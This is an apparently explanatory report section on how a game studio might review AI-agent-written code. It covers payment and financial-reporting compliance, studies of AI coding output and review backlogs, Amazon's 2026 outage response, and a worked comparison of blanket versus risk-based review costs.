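PCI DSS applies to organisations that store, process or transmit payment-card data, or that could affect its security. The PCI Security Standards Council sets several requirements in it for changes to software:

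- The company reviews software written for its own use before release and corrects security weaknesses. People, automatic tools or both can do this.
- If people do the review, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know secure coding.
- After a manual review, management must approve the change. The approver can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code.
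- Each change to a live system needs a stated reason, an account of its effect on security, a documented approval, tests, and a way to recover if it fails.
- The company separates its test systems from the live one and divides people's roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live.

A manual review therefore involves at least three people. According to the standard, this separation of duties means that two people would have to conspire to hide something. If one developer directs both the agent that writes the code and the agent that checks it, a cautious studio would count that developer as the author and have two other people review and approve the change. For small teams, the standard allows other controls on the division between test and live systems, such as giving a developer full permissions on the test system and a separate, limited account on the live one.

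The purchase token a studio receives from Google Play contains no card number. A studio that sells only through app stores will normally have no card data to protect, so these requirements are unlikely to cover its game server. The card companies and banks that run the compliance programmes make the final decision.

A studio that sells through a web shop has duties under PCI DSS even if another company processes every payment. The studio must check that the processor complies, have a written agreement with it, and review its compliance status at least once a year, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS apply to merchants who outsource all payment processing operations*. The studio usually confirms its own compliance with a questionnaire.

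The design of the checkout affects which questionnaire the studio can use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *PCI SSC Clarifies Obligations for Ecommerce Merchants That Outsource Payment Card Processing* (2025) explains that a shop cannot use the simplest one, SAQ A, if its own website supplies any part of the payment form. It may then qualify for SAQ A-EP, which adds requirements for securing the website. An agent asked to make the checkout look more like the game could move part of the form onto the studio's site, which would change the studio's obligations. Because the request would seem to be only about appearance, it makes sense to put the checkout page on the list of files that need a human reviewer.

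PCI DSS protects card data and has little to do with whether players get the right goods, so code that grants every pack twice could still meet its requirements.

The council's advice on AI is stricter than the standard's rule on code review, which by itself would allow a fully automatic review. Under the *AI Principles*, AI systems may write, test and deploy software, but a person should stay involved in, and responsible for, the process as a whole. AI should not give management approval because it cannot accept responsibility. It may supply information for the decision and carry out the work afterwards.

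The PCI Security Standards Council presents these principles as guidance, except for the requirement to follow any of its standards that already apply. The principles also allow the level of checking to vary with risk. For security updates, a responsible person might give one general approval or approve each system separately. Similarly, a studio could approve a whole class of banner changes at once but require separate approval for every change to what a purchase grants.

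### What financial-reporting controls require

A studio that sells through an app store is still responsible for its own accounts. If the studio or its parent company is listed in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies, and the controls over its financial reporting have to cover significant revenue from gems, even if the app store charges the card. Many game companies record this revenue gradually, as players use what they bought, so code that counts gems can affect the accounts long after the purchase.

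The law does not prescribe a particular form of code review. TIBCO's *IT Controls to Consider*, a software company's guide to these controls, describes the usual arrangement, in which authorised people approve, test and validate each change before it reaches the live system. Auditors look for evidence that this happened. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for such audits, they also consider technological changes in the industry and recent changes in the company's operations. A studio that has started letting agents write its purchase code should expect auditors to ask about it.

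In February 2026 COSO, the group behind a widely used framework for internal controls, applied that framework to AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). According to Deloitte's summary, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, it advises companies to set the amount of human review, approval and separation of duties by the risk of each use. UWCISA (2026), a research centre at the University of Waterloo in Canada, says the options range from repeating the AI's work in full when the risk is high to checking a sample when it is low. UWCISA considers it wrong to skip review entirely, even for low-risk work.

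A private studio usually has no such legal duty, though a listed publisher that reports the game's revenue may ask for similar evidence. For the gem offer, that evidence could be the designer's signed table, the test results, the names of the reviewer and approver, and the daily reconciliation with a note on how the studio resolved each mismatch.

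## What checking costs in speed

A studio that checked every change as carefully as the gem offer would release very little. How much speed it would lose depends on how much AI adds to a team's output. Recent studies differ on this, depending on whether they measure code, changes or finished releases.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to merge twice as many changes per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

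The average active developer's monthly submitted changes more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other causes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. On their preferred estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to 46% above the earlier level by April 2026.

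The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Developers do not seem to have inflated their output just to meet the target. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which would not happen if they were splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

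Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022. In older codebases the gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. Purchase code, where a studio has the most to lose, is often among the oldest code in a long-running game, so AI may raise output least there.

Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes at the end of the study than at the start. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold because developers made so many more changes. He and colleagues did not count production incidents, and a fault that nobody notices, such as an occasional double grant, never leads to a revert. Bug fixes also grew faster than other work. The records can't show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

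Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. That is about $19 per change, less than half the $40 assumed earlier for reviewing a store banner.

### From code written to software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, through to release. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current developers who had no recorded AI use would have been unreliable, because many of them may use AI privately.

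The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

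Both studies measured submitted changes, and the gains at that stage are similar, at 2.5 times here and about 2.1 times at the company with the target. The gain shrinks at later stages. This fits Chen and Stratton's finding that companies completed no more planned work after introducing agents. The game executive's prototype, which took four weeks when it would normally have taken four months, also fits, because a prototype is an early stage of the work.

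Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines what AI produces with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. Let X be the amount of code relative to its old level and H the human effort spent on review and release. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the example simple, output at one stage is

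Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, a studio gains more from adding an hour of review, or reducing the hours of review needed, than from faster agents.

The count of releases may understate the gain, because one release can contain more features than before. A game that updates every two weeks will show no increase even if its team produces more. The study also relies mainly on public projects, leaves out software that companies build for internal use, does not count failed releases, and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

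### How review comes to limit delivery

At the company with the target, the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Waiting time can grow much faster than the load. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer, changes that arrive at random and reviews that vary widely in length, the average wait is

W = S × b ÷ (1 − b)

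where S is the average length of a review and b is the share of the reviewer's available time that is already taken. A reviewer who is 45% busy keeps each change waiting for slightly less than the length of one review. If the load doubles to 90%, the wait becomes nine reviews, 11 times as long.

In practice, people respond to a growing queue by reading less. He and colleagues recorded what happened to review as the load grew:

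| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

When delays peaked in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure fell in 2026, mostly because fewer changes went through careful review. For changes that received a written comment, it peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before delays began to rise. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developer's other changes of similar size, although they did not go through more rounds of revision.

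In open-source projects, by contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from each of the five agents it examined merged faster on average than human-written ones, though four of the five drew more comments. Agents may get simpler tasks there, and the speed may also come from a lack of scrutiny. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged changes that a person and an AI tool had made together received no review or comment from anyone else. That share was highest, at about 87%, for contributors with no ownership of the code, and their average wait was around four hours.

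*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides the most recent figures, from October 2026, covering public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. In a typical quarter, the share of AI-written changes that a second person reviewed was 8.1 percentage points lower than for other changes. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so newer projects account for part of the drop. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

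### Who pays for the review

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) use "reviewability debt" to mean the extra work a reviewer takes on when a change arrives without a stated reason, evidence that it works, or a person who will look after it. Their survey probably covered the same 239 practitioners as their other paper, which reports practitioners' distrust of AI-written code.

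Before they spent time on an AI-written change, the respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason connected to the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, an author who answered questions, and somebody responsible for the code after the merge. They did not reject changes merely because AI had written them, but if these conditions were not met, they were more likely to postpone the change, pass it to someone else, examine it more strictly or reject it. This delays both the author and colleagues whose work is waiting in the same queue.

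A studio can shift more of the checking time back to the developer by keeping a change out of the review queue until the developer has explained it. If writing the explanation takes ten minutes and working it out from the code takes 30, the team saves 20 minutes on each change. However, an agent can write a polished explanation that the developer never reads. A reviewer can quickly test whether the developer understands the change by asking one question about it, such as what happens when a player gets a refund.

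The survey does not measure hours, but studies cited by Rahman and colleagues give some idea of the burden. A study of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code, which conflicts with the flat number of rounds at the company with the target. A study of 294 open-source projects estimated that the share of one-time contributors' changes that merged was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been, as projects protected their reviewers' time. A studio has an easier problem than those projects because its authors and reviewers work for the same employer, and the author will still be there after the review.

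### The case for moving faster

The expected-loss rule counts money lost to delay as part of the cost of a check. Suppose a new offer would earn $1,000 a day and waits two days for a reviewer. The studio loses $2,000, while the review prevents an average loss of only $800 on purchase code, so under the rule the studio should skip the review unless it can shorten the wait. The review might take 45 minutes, with the rest of the two days spent in the queue. If the studio reviews payment changes first, it keeps most of the $2,000 and still gets the review.

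Slow review can also make each release riskier. When every submission waits a day, developers have a reason to combine several changes into one submission. If each of ten changes has a 2% chance of a harmful error, a release that combines them has an 18% chance of containing at least one. If something goes wrong, the team has to find out which change caused it, and reverting the release also removes the other nine. With separate releases, the latest change is usually the cause, and the team can undo it alone.

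Supporters of faster release also argue that a long queue encourages careless approval. At the company with the target, the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, so the numbers don't measure carelessness directly. They do suggest that when busy people are asked to approve more changes, they approve more but add little criticism. AI assistance may not solve this, since Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones.

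These are good reasons to remove reviews that catch little. Meta's RADAR did this and cut the median time to close a change, probably by about 77%. The reasons apply less well to code that moves money, because reverting the code doesn't recover gems that players have already spent.

### Amazon's change of policy

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. The company's response became a well-known example of a firm tightening review because of AI, but the facts are disputed.

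The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the claim. The newspaper had seen an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors. It also reported that someone deleted a reference to AI from a document before the meeting about the outages.

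Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon specifically denied having a rule about senior approval.

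The evidence is better for a different measure, Amazon's temporary safety practices. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's technology, wrote that they would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, says the policy covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems that can directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a 90-day policy that included ordering and payments.

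The two accounts are compatible if the extra checks applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI had helped. That rule would be more useful than the one the newspaper described. Requiring senior approval for all AI-assisted work would send changes to hat colours and payment code to the same few people, and it would miss dangerous changes written without AI. It also would not have stopped an engineer from acting on bad advice, unless that action went through review.

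Amazon's cloud business made a similar change after an earlier outage in one service, Cost Explorer. According to The Stack, it required peer review for access to production but denied that an AI agent had caused the outage.

In its statement, Amazon gives no figure for how much work the extra checks delayed and does not mention the 90-day reset. The case therefore shows where one large company chose to slow down, but not whether the slowdown was worthwhile.

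### Two policies for 100 changes a week

Suppose a studio's agents submit 100 changes a week, and eight of them touch money. The figures below are illustrative. They use the losses from the sorting section: a 2% chance of an $80,000 error in each payment change, and a 5% chance of a $50 error in each of the others. For each group of changes, the expected loss that remains after review is

number of changes × p × L × (1 − d)

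Under the first policy, a person spends 45 minutes on every change and catches half of the harmful errors. Under the second, reviewers spend three hours on each payment change, catch 90% of the harmful errors in those changes, and read a random 5% of the other changes.

| | Review everything | Review by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time each week | 75 hours | About 27 hours |
| Loss left in the 8 payment changes | $6,400 | $1,280 |
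| Loss left in the 92 other changes | $115 | $230 |
| Total expected loss each week | $6,515 | $1,510 |

The second column does not account for the few dollars of errors that the sample would catch. With no human review, the expected loss would be $13,030.

Under the first policy, reviewers spend 69 of their 75 hours on the 92 changes that don't involve payments, which saves $115, or less than $2 an hour. The six hours they spend on payment changes save $6,400. These savings are averages, and the studio's actual losses would be occasional and large. An $80,000 error would get past the reviewers about four times a year under the first policy and slightly less than once a year under the second.

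Some assumptions matter much more than others.

| Assumption | Loss if the studio reviews everything | Loss if it reviews by risk |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $6,515 | $1,510 |
| Three hours of checking catch 70% of payment errors | $6,515 | $4,070 |
| Three hours catch only 50% | $6,515 | $6,630 |
| The studio wrongly sorts one payment change a week as low-stakes | $6,515 | $2,950 |
| It wrongly sorts four of the eight | $6,515 | $7,270 |
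| An error in the other changes costs $2,500, not $50 | $12,150 | $12,780 |

The 90% catch rate is the most doubtful number. The best AI reviewer in the Django experiment caught 55% of difficult errors, and no study described here shows people catching 90% by reading code. To reach 90%, the three hours would have to include the tests, random sequences and trial purchases described for the gem offer. But the extra checking can be worthwhile at a lower rate. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, the 18 extra hours on payment changes cost $1,800 a week and pay for themselves once the share of errors caught rises from 50% to about 64%.

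Even if a three-hour review caught no more errors than a 45-minute one, reviewing by risk would leave almost the same loss as reviewing everything and take 48 fewer hours. The time saving depends instead on errors in the other 92 changes being cheap. If they cost more than about $2,200 on average, reviewing everything leaves the smaller loss, so medium-risk changes, such as those to reward rates, belong at the standard level of review.

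The main danger of the second policy is sorting changes wrongly. Sorting one payment change a week as low-stakes nearly doubles the expected loss, because that change alone carries $1,600 of risk, more than the other seven payment changes and all the low-stakes changes combined.

The 5% sample is a slow way to discover misplaced payment changes. If the studio misplaces one each week, the sample has only about a 49% chance of including any of them in three months. Checking the sorting directly is faster. A person who spent two minutes on each of the 92 changes, asking only whether it could affect money, would need about three hours a week. If that caught half of the misplaced changes, it would save an average of $720 a week, or about $235 for each hour of checking. The automatic comparison of the shop before and after each change could do much of this checking without taking anyone's time.
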